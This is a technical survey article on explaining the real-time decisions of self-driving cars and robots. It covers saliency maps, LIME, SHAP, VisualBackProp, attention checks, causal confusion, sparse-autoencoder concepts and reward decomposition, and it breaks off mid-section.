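# Explaining the real-time decisions of self-driving cars and mobile robots

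## How a chain of decisions differs from a single classification

Research on explainable artificial intelligence tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people. Its best-known methods come from work on classifiers, which take one input, such as a photograph or a product review, and return one label. A self-driving car or mobile robot, by contrast, is an agent, a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions, each of which changes what it observes next. Baier, Keane and colleagues write in *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, the report of a September 2024 seminar, that research has mostly explained how a model maps an input to an output, and that behaviour extending over time has only recently drawn attention.

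Consider a car that travels at 50 km/h towards a parked van, with a zebra crossing just beyond it. A pedestrian on the pavement walks towards the road and disappears behind the van. Half a second later the car slows. A passenger who looks up at that moment sees a van and an empty crossing, and asks why. (Researchers call the car whose behaviour needs explaining the ego vehicle, to tell it apart from the traffic around it.)

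### What heat maps, LIME and SHAP compute

Three of the most widely used explanation methods are forms of feature attribution, which scores each input by its influence on one output.

A heat map, or saliency map, draws these scores over an image. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computed the derivative of a network's score for a class, such as "dog", with respect to every pixel. The derivative measures how far the score would move if that pixel changed slightly. A single backward pass through the network yields all the derivatives, so this is very fast. The maps tend to be noisy, though, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a coarser alternative called Grad-CAM, which works on the feature maps inside a late layer of the network. It averages the gradients over each feature map to get that map's weight, takes the weighted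 sum of the maps and keeps only the positive part. The result is a blurry patch of colour over the region that supports the class.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to explain any classifier without looking inside it. For an image, LIME works like this:

1. Cut the image into patches of similar pixels, called super-pixels.
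2. Grey out a random selection of patches and record the model's output on the altered image. Repeat this many times.
3. Fit a simple weighted sum that predicts the output from which patches are present, and let altered images close to the original count for more.
4. Show the patches with the largest weights.

For text, words replace patches. The weighted sum is a surrogate model, a simpler, readable model that imitates an opaque one. Here, it imitates the opaque model only near one input.

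LIME can reveal that a classifier works for the wrong reason. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might rely on. After they saw which patches LIME highlighted, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

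SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from a base value, the model's average output before any feature comes in, and then add the features one at a time. Each addition moves the output. Because the size of the move can depend on the order, SHAP averages over all orders. The score of feature i is

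φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where M is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and f(S) is the model's expected output given only the features in S.

Suppose a braking command runs from 0 to 1, the average command is 0.1, and the model outputs 0.6 in the scene with the van. The van and the crossing each raise the command by 0.1 alone, and together they raise it by 0.5. The van therefore adds 0.1 if it is counted first and 0.4 if it is counted second, which averages to 0.25. The crossing also averages 0.25, and adding both contributions to the average command gives the model's output, 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.6.

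Lundberg and Lee showed that only this division satisfies three conditions: the scores add up to the output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when its effect grows. Exact scores take a lot of computation, since twenty features already have more than a million subsets, so practical versions sample the subsets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the uniqueness result doesn't settle how to value the output when some features are missing. This is a difficulty for the car because "no van" could mean a grey patch where the van stood, an empty street, or a street with the pedestrian in full view, and the three would probably lead to quite different braking.

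All three methods can be applied to the frame in which the car begins to slow, with the braking command in place of the class score. The heat map might highlight the edge of the van and the stripes of the crossing. With LIME, greying out the van might lower the command most. SHAP might split the credit between the van and the crossing. Even if all of this were accurate, the passenger would still think that the car brakes for vans, because the pedestrian has no pixels in the frame and so cannot receive a score.

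### States, actions and rewards

The vocabulary for chains of decisions comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the standard definitions. A state is the situation at one moment, described by features such as the car's speed and the positions of other road users. Often the agent receives only an observation, a partial view of the state. A pedestrian hidden behind a van, for example, is part of the state but not of the camera's observation. An action is what the agent does in a state. The policy is the rule, often a neural network, that determines the agent's action from what it observes. A reward is a number that scores the immediate outcome of an action.

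The agent's aim is a high total of rewards over time, which researchers call the return. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, define the return from time t as

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

up to the end of the task. Here r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, sets how much later rewards count against earlier ones. The action value, or Q-value, is the return an agent expects if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. "Expects" means a statistical average over what might happen.

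In the van example, suppose the car gets a reward of 1 for each step at normal speed, 0 for each step of braking and −100 for a collision, and that γ is 0.9. If the car brakes for two steps and then passes safely, its return is 0 + 0 + 0.81 = 0.81. If it keeps its speed, nine times out of ten it passes safely and the return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. One time in ten, the pedestrian steps out at the third step and the car hits them, so the return is 1 + 0.9 − 81 = −79.1. The average return for keeping speed is about −5.5, so braking has the higher action value. Keeping speed has the higher immediate reward, 1 rather than 0, and braking is better only because of the one-in-ten chance of a collision two steps later.

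Many driving systems have no such reward. Some imitate recordings of human drivers, and others use a planner that minimises a hand-written cost function. A system that only imitates may have no action values to inspect, even though a passenger would ask it the same question.

### What a chain of decisions adds

Some methods for explaining classifiers carry over to agents. A policy network maps features to an action, much as a classifier maps features to a label, and Gajcin and Dusparic note that researchers have reused heat maps, LIME and SHAP on agents for this reason. But the causes of an agent's decision can lie outside the current input. In their example, an agent in a grid world moves right because it picked up a blue key some steps earlier and the blue lock lies to the right, so nothing about its current square explains the move.

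In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021) attribute this difference to how the data arise. A classifier treats each photograph as a separate case, whereas an agent reaches a state only because of its action in the previous one. The agent's history is therefore a chain of causes that an explanation can follow backwards or forwards. In the street, following the chain backwards leads to the pedestrian who was visible half a second ago.

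A longer input can improve the explanation, but it still leaves out the purpose of the action. If the attribution method is given the last two seconds of video, it may well assign a score to the pedestrian, which is an improvement provided the policy itself uses the earlier frames or keeps some memory of them. Baier, Keane and colleagues argue in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, a 2026 overview, that feature attribution on a policy can reveal which features influenced an action, but not how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences. Scores on past frames therefore can't show that the car slows so that it can still stop if someone steps out.

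Attributing expected return to an agent's input features is one way to try to account for future consequences, but it is easy to get wrong. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) examines the use of Shapley values, the quantities behind SHAP, to divide up the output of a value function, the part of an agent that predicts return. The resulting scores explain the function's predictions but not how the agent behaves or how well it performs, because the calculation hides features from the value function while the policy continues to use them. A follow-up, *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), separates three targets of explanation: behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour, and the prediction of that outcome. Explaining the outcome requires hiding a feature from the policy itself and calculating how much return the policy then loses.

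Other people complicate explanations further. Dazeley and colleagues sort explanations by level. The lowest covers an immediate reaction to the input, the next covers the agent's current goal, and the third covers its prediction of what others intend. In the van example, these might be "the van and the crossing raised the braking command", "the car must be able to stop before the crossing" and "the pedestrian is likely to step out". Their earlier literature review found that most research was at the lowest level.

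People also respond to what the car does. A pedestrian who notices it slowing may take this as an invitation to cross. This matters for counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different, and for contrastive questions, which take the form "why this action and not that one?" If the car braked, a recording of the drive shows only how the pedestrian responded to braking, so anyone who wants to compare braking with keeping going has to model how she would have responded if the car had not slowed.

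Some experimental evidence suggests that attribution works less well on chains of decisions, though it comes from software agents. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared SHAP and LIME on a classification task and on language-model agents that complete tasks over many steps. On the classification task, the methods gave stable feature rankings (a rank correlation of 0.86). On the agents, they could show which broad kinds of behaviour were associated with success across many runs, but could not reliably locate what went wrong in a particular failed run. Checking each run's full log against a list of behavioural rules did locate it, and showed that inconsistent tracking of the state was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. However, a language model did that checking, and booking flights is very different from braking a vehicle. Chaduvula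 and colleagues also accept that attribution at a single step can be informative if it comes with the alternatives the agent had, the state behind the choice and a way to link one step to the next.

"Why did the car slow?" is ambiguous even with all this in hand. Baier and colleagues distinguish three things that an explanation may be about:

- **The decision sequence.** This covers the actions, the states the agent passes through, its goals and the influences on them. For the van, the answer runs from the glimpse of the pedestrian to the planned stop or the return to normal speed.
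- **The algorithm.** This covers how the agent arrives at decisions, for instance how a planner searches among possible paths, or how training shaped the policy. An engineer who wonders why the car braked half a second late may need this.
- **The environment.** This covers the agent's model of the world and any mismatch with reality. Did the car still represent a pedestrian behind the van, or had its tracking software dropped her?

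A fault in one part of the system can look like a fault in another. For example, braking that seems too cautious may be a sensible response to a wrong estimate of the pedestrian's position, and changing the policy would then fix the wrong part.

### A time budget

An agent's explanations also have a deadline. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that a car's controller runs at 10 Hz, issuing a command every 100 milliseconds, and that one query to its network takes 20 milliseconds. A LIME-style method that needs 1,000 queries, one after another, takes 20 seconds. In that time, a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) covers about 278 metres, leaving the van far behind, and the controller issues 200 more commands.

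Parallel hardware changes the sum, because the altered images do not depend on one another and a graphics processor can handle many at once. How much it helps depends on what happens to the time per batch:

| Computation | Time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| One control cycle at 10 Hz | 0.1 s | 1.4 m |
| 1,000 queries one at a time, 20 ms each | 20 s | 278 m |
| 10 batches of 100, 20 ms per batch | 0.2 s | 2.8 m |
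| 10 batches of 100, 60 ms per batch | 0.6 s | 8.3 m |

The third row is the ideal case, in which a batch of 100 takes no longer than a single query. Even this takes two control cycles, and the explainer may be competing with the controller for the same processor. A gradient heat map needs only one backward pass, so it is much more likely to fit in the time available. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, a large image network, and under three seconds for a simpler type of model with 5,000 samples on a laptop. Those figures are for old hardware, but the total time still grows with the number of queries and the time each one takes.

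Latency, the time between an input arriving and the output being ready, matters more for some uses than for others. A safety driver who might take over needs the explanation within moments, while an engineer reviewing yesterday's drive can wait ten minutes.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A fast explanation can still be false. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that researchers often conflate. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that produced the output. "Slowing for a pedestrian behind the van" is highly plausible, but it is unfaithful if the network slows for every parked van, and the passenger has no way to tell.

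Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when people act on it. They also argue that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Showing that people work better with the explanations does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting revealed nothing about how the model reached its answers.

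An explanation's faithfulness has to be tested on the model itself. One test, called erasure, is to remove the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes. Another is to scramble the network's learned weights. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) restates a 2018 finding that if a method's output stays the same after this scrambling, the method explains nothing about the model. A third is to use models simple enough that the important inputs are known. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with text classifiers that used at most ten words for any review, and LIME recovered over 90% of those words. For a large driving network, the important inputs aren't known in advance. The natural test for the car is to replay the scene in a simulator without the pedestrian. If the car brakes just as hard, the explanation that it braked for the pedestrian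 was wrong.

Jacovi and Goldberg do not think any method will pass every test, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will depart from it somewhere. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given task or range of inputs. That standard seems right for driving too, as long as someone has checked the method on the inputs that matter, since one that is faithful on an empty motorway may not be faithful beside a parked van.

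### Before, during and long after the act

When a classifier returns a label, the explanation simply follows. An agent is still acting, and Baier and colleagues point out that it could treat giving an explanation as yet another action, with its own best moment. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines the options by comparing the time of the explanation with the time of the event: before, during or after. (The term "post-hoc" causes some confusion here. In this scheme it means after the event, whereas surveys of reinforcement learning often use it for any explanation of an opaque policy that has finished training, even one that appears before the car acts.)

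*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) describes a system for autonomous ships that explains a manoeuvre before making it, because a human supervisor needs time to take in the explanation before responding. The system simulates its own ship and the surrounding vessels forward in five-second steps and reruns its planner at each step. It generates the explanation when the planner first departs from the set course in the simulation. Predicted positions become less reliable the further ahead the system looks, so an early explanation may describe a manoeuvre that never happens. Similarly, the car could announce "preparing to slow, pedestrian near the van" and then not need to slow because the pedestrian turned back.

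An explanation given during the action avoids much of that guesswork, but the system has to produce it in the time available and convey it to a passenger who may already be alarmed by the braking.

Long after a decision, there is plenty of time to explain it, but it is difficult to link the explanation to the original decision. *RT-VLA* (2026) describes a vision-language-action driving model, which takes in camera images and text and outputs language and actions. While the car drives, a lightweight branch of the model predicts its path and the full language module stays idle. After a failure, such as running a red light, engineers can pass the logged frames to the language module, which writes comments on the scene, the intended manoeuvre and the risks. This is a sensible way to keep explanation from slowing down control. But the language module was not running when the car ran the light,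 so its comments could be plausible and still misstate why the car did so.

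## Heat maps of a steering network

An explanation reflects a decision more closely when it comes from the network activity that produced the decision. The chip maker NVIDIA tried this on PilotNet, an experimental network that steered a test car from camera images. Its engineers developed VisualBackProp, a heat-map method fast enough to run while the car drove, and a screen in the car displayed the heat maps.

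PilotNet is an easy case for a heat map. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) describes the network, which receives one image at a time from a front-facing camera and outputs one number, 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn. On a straight road r is infinite, so 1/r is zero. The network does not control the brakes, and it has no memory of earlier frames, so whatever causes its output must lie in the current image.

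The engineers trained PilotNet to imitate human drivers by pairing each recorded image with the driver's steering. They added images altered to make the car appear off-centre, each paired with a command that would bring it back to the middle of the lane. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports that PilotNet has 250,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A later version, described in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), outputs a trajectory instead of a steering command.

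### From the deepest layer back to the image

In PilotNet, an image passes through a fixed normalisation step, five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Each filter's grid of responses is called a feature map. The first three convolutional layers use 5 × 5 filters that move two positions at a time, so each layer roughly halves the width and height of the maps. The last two use 3 × 3 filters that move one position at a time. The fully connected layers combine the values in the last feature maps into a steering command.

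Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, start from the intuition that deeper feature maps contain less that is irrelevant to the output. But deep maps are also coarse. In one network that they trained on public road recordings, the image measures 640 × 135 pixels and the deepest maps are 17 cells wide and one cell high. On their own, those maps could only show which vertical strip of the image mattered. VisualBackProp sharpens them with the finer maps from earlier layers:

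1. Run the network as usual. In each convolutional layer, set negative responses to zero (the network does this anyway) and average all the feature maps, which leaves one map per layer.
2. Enlarge the deepest averaged map to the size of the map in the layer before it, by spreading each value over the area that its filter covered.
3. Multiply the two maps cell by cell.
4. Enlarge the product, multiply it by the next averaged map, and continue back to the image.
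5. Rescale the final mask to run from 0 to 1 and lay it over the camera image.

In a made-up example, the deepest layer has two cells, holding 0 and 3, and the layer before it has four, holding 5, 1, 0 and 2. Enlarging the deeper map to four cells gives 0, 0, 3, 3, and multiplying the two maps cell by cell gives 0, 0, 0, 6. The earlier layer's strongest response, 5, is lost because the deeper layer had no response there, and the mask keeps only places that are active in every layer.

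The method needs less computation than the network's own forward pass. On a laptop graphics processor, Bojarski and colleagues found that it averaged 2.0 milliseconds per mask, compared with 24.6 for layer-wise relevance propagation, an established method that gave very similar pictures. A car at 50 km/h covers about three centimetres in 2 milliseconds, so the delay is not a problem.

The masks looked sensible. In one street scene, PilotNet's mask covered the lane lines and the bases of cars but left out a nearly horizontal line from a crosswalk. On a road without painted lanes it covered the parked cars, and on another the grass at the edge. It also covered a partly hidden construction vehicle of a kind that, as far as Bojarski and colleagues knew, had never appeared in the training data. In the example of the van and the pedestrian, PilotNet's mask would probably cover the base of the van,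 because it marks the edge of the drivable road, and leave out the zebra crossing. The masks could also help with debugging. On one sharp turn, the steering-wheel angle predicted by a network trained for the VisualBackProp experiments was off by about 21 degrees, and its mask highlighted a poor visual cue.

### What the mask leaves out of the calculation

The VisualBackProp paper includes a mathematical account of what the mask measures. It treats the network as a set of paths along which a pixel's value flows to the last convolutional layer. By its definition, the contribution of pixel X is

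φ(X) = γ(X) × Σ over paths P of Π over connections e in P of [ aₑ / (aₑ + bₑ) ] × wₑ

where γ(X) is the pixel's value, wₑ is the learned weight of a connection, and aₑ and bₑ are the activation and bias of the neuron it leads to. VisualBackProp calculates something simpler:

φ_VBP(X) = c × γ(X) × Σ over paths P of Π over connections e in P of aₑ

where c is a constant. The weights and biases have dropped out. Bojarski and colleagues argue that the difference is small in practice when the filters are small, because each pixel then has few paths. Even so, weights can be negative and activations after the zeroing step cannot. A pixel that suppresses later responses along one path and raises them along another may contribute almost nothing overall, while the simpler sum only ever adds.

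Both formulas also stop at the last convolutional layer, before the three fully connected layers that produce the steering command. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) uses the method but argues that this makes it hard to claim the mask truly shows the region that contributes to the output. The objection is serious, because replacing the weights of those three layers with random numbers would send the car off the road but leave the mask for any given image unchanged. The mask also can't show whether a marked object made the network steer left or right.

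The evidence for the masks therefore comes from an experiment. Bojarski and colleagues selected the pixels where PilotNet's mask exceeded a threshold and widened those regions by 30 pixels. They then shifted either the marked regions, the rest of the image, or the whole image sideways, and plotted the median change in PilotNet's steering output, 1/r, over 200 images against the size of the shift. When they moved only the marked regions, steering changed in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as when they moved the whole image. Moving only the rest had a much smaller effect.

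This is good evidence that the marked regions together mostly control the steering, and the test includes the fully connected layers, which the mask ignores. It's weaker evidence for any single mask, because a median over 200 images can hide frames in which the method fails. The 30-pixel margin, which the engineers chose by trial, also matters because it adds a good deal of unmarked road to the "marked" class. They report no comparison with other regions of the same total area, such as a plain band around the lane edges, which might have done about as well.

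### Attention weights and masked regions

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built the heat map into the steering network itself and then checked each coloured region separately. Their network uses five convolutional layers to turn an image into a grid of 10 × 20 locations, each described by 64 numbers. An attention mechanism gives every location a weight:

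αₜ,ᵢ = exp( f(xₜ,ᵢ, hₜ₋₁) ) / Σⱼ exp( f(xₜ,ⱼ, hₜ₋₁) )

Here xₜ,ᵢ is the description of location i at time t, hₜ₋₁ is the network's memory of earlier frames, and f is a small learned function that scores the location. The division makes the weights add up to 1. Three locations that score 2, 1 and 0 would get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network multiplies each location's description by its weight before it predicts the turning radius, so a location with a weight near zero has almost no effect on the steering in that frame.

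Adding attention did not make the steering noticeably worse. On recordings from the company Comma.ai, the network with attention had an average error of 2.44 to 2.56 degrees, depending on a training setting, compared with 2.54 degrees for a similar network without it. The differences were also small on two other sets of recordings.

A high attention weight shows only that the network passed a location on for further processing. Kim and Canny give the example of trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. The network has to process them further to distinguish them from signs. To remove such regions from the map, Kim and Canny scatter 500 points over it, with more points where attention is higher, and group nearby points into clusters across space and time. They outline each cluster, black out the pixels inside it and run the network again. If the prediction gets no worse, they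 delete the region from the map.

By this test, 62% of the attended regions in the Comma.ai recordings were spurious, as were 58% in a set of highway recordings from a Hyundai research centre. This matters for anyone who reads attention maps as explanations, because more than half of the coloured regions made no measurable difference even though attention, unlike a VisualBackProp mask, is part of this network's calculation.

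The exact percentages may be unreliable. The method blacks out one region at a time, and the left and right lane lines carry much the same information. If the network can steer by either, removing just one might change little, and both would be classed as spurious. The method also measures accuracy against the human driver's steering, so a region could affect the command without making it more accurate and still count as spurious. Black polygons on a road are also unlike anything in the training data. The filtering takes extra time because each region requires another run of the network.

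### The brake light on the dashboard

A heat map can correctly show which pixels matter and still reveal little about what is wrong with a policy. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) illustrate this with a hypothetical car that learns from recordings of a human driver. The camera image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the network learns to brake when it is on. The network scores well on the recordings but fails on the road, where no human driver brakes first to turn on the light. A network trained on images without the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians ahead instead, and it drives well.

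De Haan and colleagues built an equivalent of the lamp thought experiment in Atari video games. They printed a symbol for the previous action on each frame and trained identical networks on the same demonstrations with and without the symbol. In Pong, the networks that saw the symbol predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but scored lower when they played.

They also reproduce driving results that Wang and colleagues obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One network received the car's past positions as well as an overhead image, and the other received only the image:

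| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision figures vary a lot between runs, but the overall pattern is the same as in Pong. With more information, predictions improve but driving gets worse. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the most common form of this failure the copycat problem, in which a policy that sees its own recent past learns to repeat its last action.

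Would a heat map expose the lamp? Probably, in a frame where it is lit. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, ran a close parallel. Their heat maps come from perturbation: blur a small area around position (i, j), run the network again, and record how far its action scores move. The heat at that position is

S(t, i, j) = ½ ‖ π(I₁:ₜ) − π(I′₁:ₜ) ‖²

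where π gives the network's raw scores for the possible actions, I₁:ₜ is the sequence of frames so far, and I′₁:ₜ is the same sequence with the blur in the latest frame. They did this for every fifth pixel in each direction. On an 80 × 80 image that means 256 extra runs, or about five seconds per frame if each run takes 20 milliseconds and they happen one after another.

Greydanus and colleagues created an agent that plays well for the wrong reason by adding "hint pixels" to the top of each frame that encoded an expert's most likely move. A control agent received random values in the same place. Both agents played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching. The heat maps showed a clear difference between them in all three games. The researchers also showed 31 students videos of the two Breakout agents and asked which had the more robust strategy. Without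 heat maps, 35.5% chose the control agent and 48.4% chose the one that relied on hints. With heat maps, 58.1% chose the control agent and 25.8% chose the other. The method succeeded in this setting, where the right answer was known.

The lamp is a harder case in some respects. A heat map that colours the lamp doesn't show that braking turns it on, so the viewer has to know that already. The heat map would colour the brake lights of the car in front in the same way, even though those are a good reason to brake.

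When a pedestrian steps out, the car keeps going because the dashboard lamp is dark. A heat map of this frame, the most dangerous one, could fail to highlight the lamp at all, because blurring a dark lamp leaves it dark and VisualBackProp multiplies by activations that may be close to zero there.

In the copycat problem, the false cue may have no specific location in the picture. If a policy infers its last action from how fast the whole scene is moving, the heat map may well highlight road edges and lane lines, as a viewer would expect. Greydanus and colleagues acknowledge a related gap. Their agents had a memory, and blurring part of the latest frame does not show what an agent remembers from earlier ones.

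To find the true causes, De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could run with any subset of its inputs switched off. They let it act with different subsets and kept the subset that earned the most reward. On two simple control tasks, this worked within tens of trial runs. But a real car cannot safely try out policies that might ignore pedestrians, so this kind of search should be done in a simulator.

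### Changing the game to test the map

People usually infer a strategy from a heat map, not just which pixels matter. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers check such inferences. In 11 papers on game-playing agents, they found 46 claims based on heat maps. Forty of these went beyond describing where the agent was focusing and proposed an explanation of its behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

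Atrey and colleagues then tested three such inferences. Blurring or greying out pixels creates frames that the game could never produce, so they changed the state of the game and rendered a new frame from it. They wrote each inference in a fixed form: these objects are salient, so the agent has learned this concept, which produces this behaviour. If the inference is correct, the heat on the map should follow the concept when the objects move.

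In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall, and the ball then bounces around behind it. A popular claim is that these agents aim at tunnels, and Greydanus and colleagues had seen heat settle on the tunnel site and remain there. Atrey and colleagues found that what their agent had learned depended on where the tunnel was. When they moved the whole brick pattern sideways, tunnel included, the heat on the tunnel weakened if the bricks moved left and grew if they moved right. Mirroring the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original heat pattern.

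The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The score display often had as much heat as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score as a guide. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's performance suffered to different degrees, but the heat on the score hardly changed. Correlations between the change in heat and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant. In the last test, enemies near the player seemed to have more heat, as they should if the agent had learned to avoid them. But over 1,000 frames, the relationship between distance and heat was weak at most and had no consistent direction, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on the heat.

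In Breakout, the heat map may have been accurate and people's interpretation of it too general, since an agent could have learned to use tunnels on one side only. The score test is stronger evidence against the maps, because the agent's behaviour changed while the maps stayed nearly the same. Atrey and colleagues conclude that heat maps are useful for forming hypotheses but unreliable as explanations. Their evidence comes from one type of agent and two old games, though the procedure would be easy to use in a driving simulator. To check whether a car slows for a van because it could hide someone, an engineer could replace the van with a low trailer that hides nobody and see whether both the braking and the heat disappear.

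### Attribution and internal concepts since 2025

Driving models since PilotNet have come to use several cameras, the car's recent motion and a route instruction to plan a trajectory, but engineers still draw heat maps for them. *TuringPAI* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients to seven camera views at once to check whether a more efficient version of a driving model still uses the important visual cues. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline image to the real one. In one scene, the efficient version's map shows stronger heat around a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user than the original model's map does. *TuringPAI* describes this as a qualitative difference that may indicate an additional cue, which is about as much as a heat map can support, given the experience with Atari.

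*Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026) looks for signs in heat maps that a planner may fail, since planners can fail in scenes that look harmless and succeed in ones that look dangerous. It uses three driving models and the nuScenes collection of recorded drives. A warning signal only has to occur alongside bad plans, so it could be very useful to a safety driver without accurately explaining why a plan was bad.

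Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) argue in *Driving the Wrong Way* that heat maps show where a model focuses but not what it has learned to represent. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that makes the driving model's internal activations easier to interpret. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so the autoencoder turns the list of activations x into a longer list z in which only a few entries are active at once. It learns a dictionary D such that x ≈ Dz, with as little error as possible. Each entry of z is a candidate concept, which researchers name by looking at the scenes that activate it most.

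Motzkus and Bernhard apply this just before the part of the model that scores candidate trajectories, which lets them link concepts to separate scores for collisions, traffic lights and progress. They use gradients to estimate each concept's influence on a score. For the most influential concepts, they replace the concept's value with its average over the data and measure how much the score changes. Suppressing concepts associated with errors improved collision avoidance, traffic-light compliance and staying within the drivable area, without retraining. That is much better evidence of a causal role than a highlighted region, although the name a researcher gave the concept may still be wrong.

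Similar interventions work on related models. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found internal directions for speed and direction of motion in robot models and changed the robot's behaviour by activating them as it ran. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that shifting a model's activity along directions that encode visual concepts changes its description of an image to match. The experiment tested the model's descriptions, and a planner might use the same information differently or not at all.

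*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a modern version of the PilotNet study. The planner it examines uses a single front camera, the car's past motion and a route instruction (left, right or straight). A sparse autoencoder's features fell into four groups, which matched left turns, right turns, slow straight driving and fast straight driving. The groups recovered the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy, which is less impressive than it sounds because the part of the network under study receives the route instruction and past motion as inputs.

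Their other tests are more informative. They used an image-editing model to change only the picture, for instance by adding a stop sign or altering a traffic light, and found features that responded consistently. They also turned individual features up or down and recalculated the plan. Sideways movement, curvature and braking changed steadily with the size of the adjustment. Together, these tests link features to the scene and to the planner's behavior, the connection Atrey and colleagues found missing from claims about heat maps.

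Gagvani and colleagues also measured how much of this internal activity depends on the camera. They ran 9,000 images through the planner, each with three route instructions and two histories of past motion. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining two-thirds came from the route instruction and past motion, which a heat map laid over the camera image cannot show. The exact split depends on which routes and histories they chose.

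## Explaining an action by its expected consequences

Heat maps and internal features link an action to the inputs behind it. In many reinforcement-learning agents, action values can also help explain a decision. *CLIP-RLDrive* (2024) plots these values for a simulated car at an intersection. "Faster" has the higher value at first, the value of "slow down" rises as the car gets close, and the value of "faster" rises again afterwards. The paper interprets this as caution. But an action value adds up every future reward into one number, so the plot can't show whether the risk of a collision went up or the prospect of progress went down.

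Explanations based on an action's expected consequences are fairly common. Saulières counts 16 works that explain an action by the states likely to follow it and 10 that use the rewards. Researchers have split an action's expected reward in two main ways, by kind of reward and by time.

### Splitting the value by kind of reward

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, start from a reward that is a sum of meaningful parts, such as progress, collisions and comfort. The action value is then a sum of the same parts:

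Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Here s is the state, a is the action, and Q_c is the expected future reward of kind c. To explain why the agent chose action a₁ over a₂, they subtract one from the other, part by part:

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

Suppose a car at a junction can go or wait, with these invented values:

| | Progress | Collision risk | Comfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | +8 | −6 | −1 | 1 |
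| Wait | +3 | −0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Wait minus go | −5 | +5.5 | +1 | +1.5 |

The car waits because 2.5 is more than 1. Waiting loses 5 on progress, but gains 5.5 on safety and 1 on comfort.

Three parts are easy to read, but some agents have more than ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, which they call a minimal sufficient explanation. If d is the total size of the disadvantages, the explanation is

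MSX⁺ = the smallest set M of reward kinds for which Σ_{c in M} Δ_c > d

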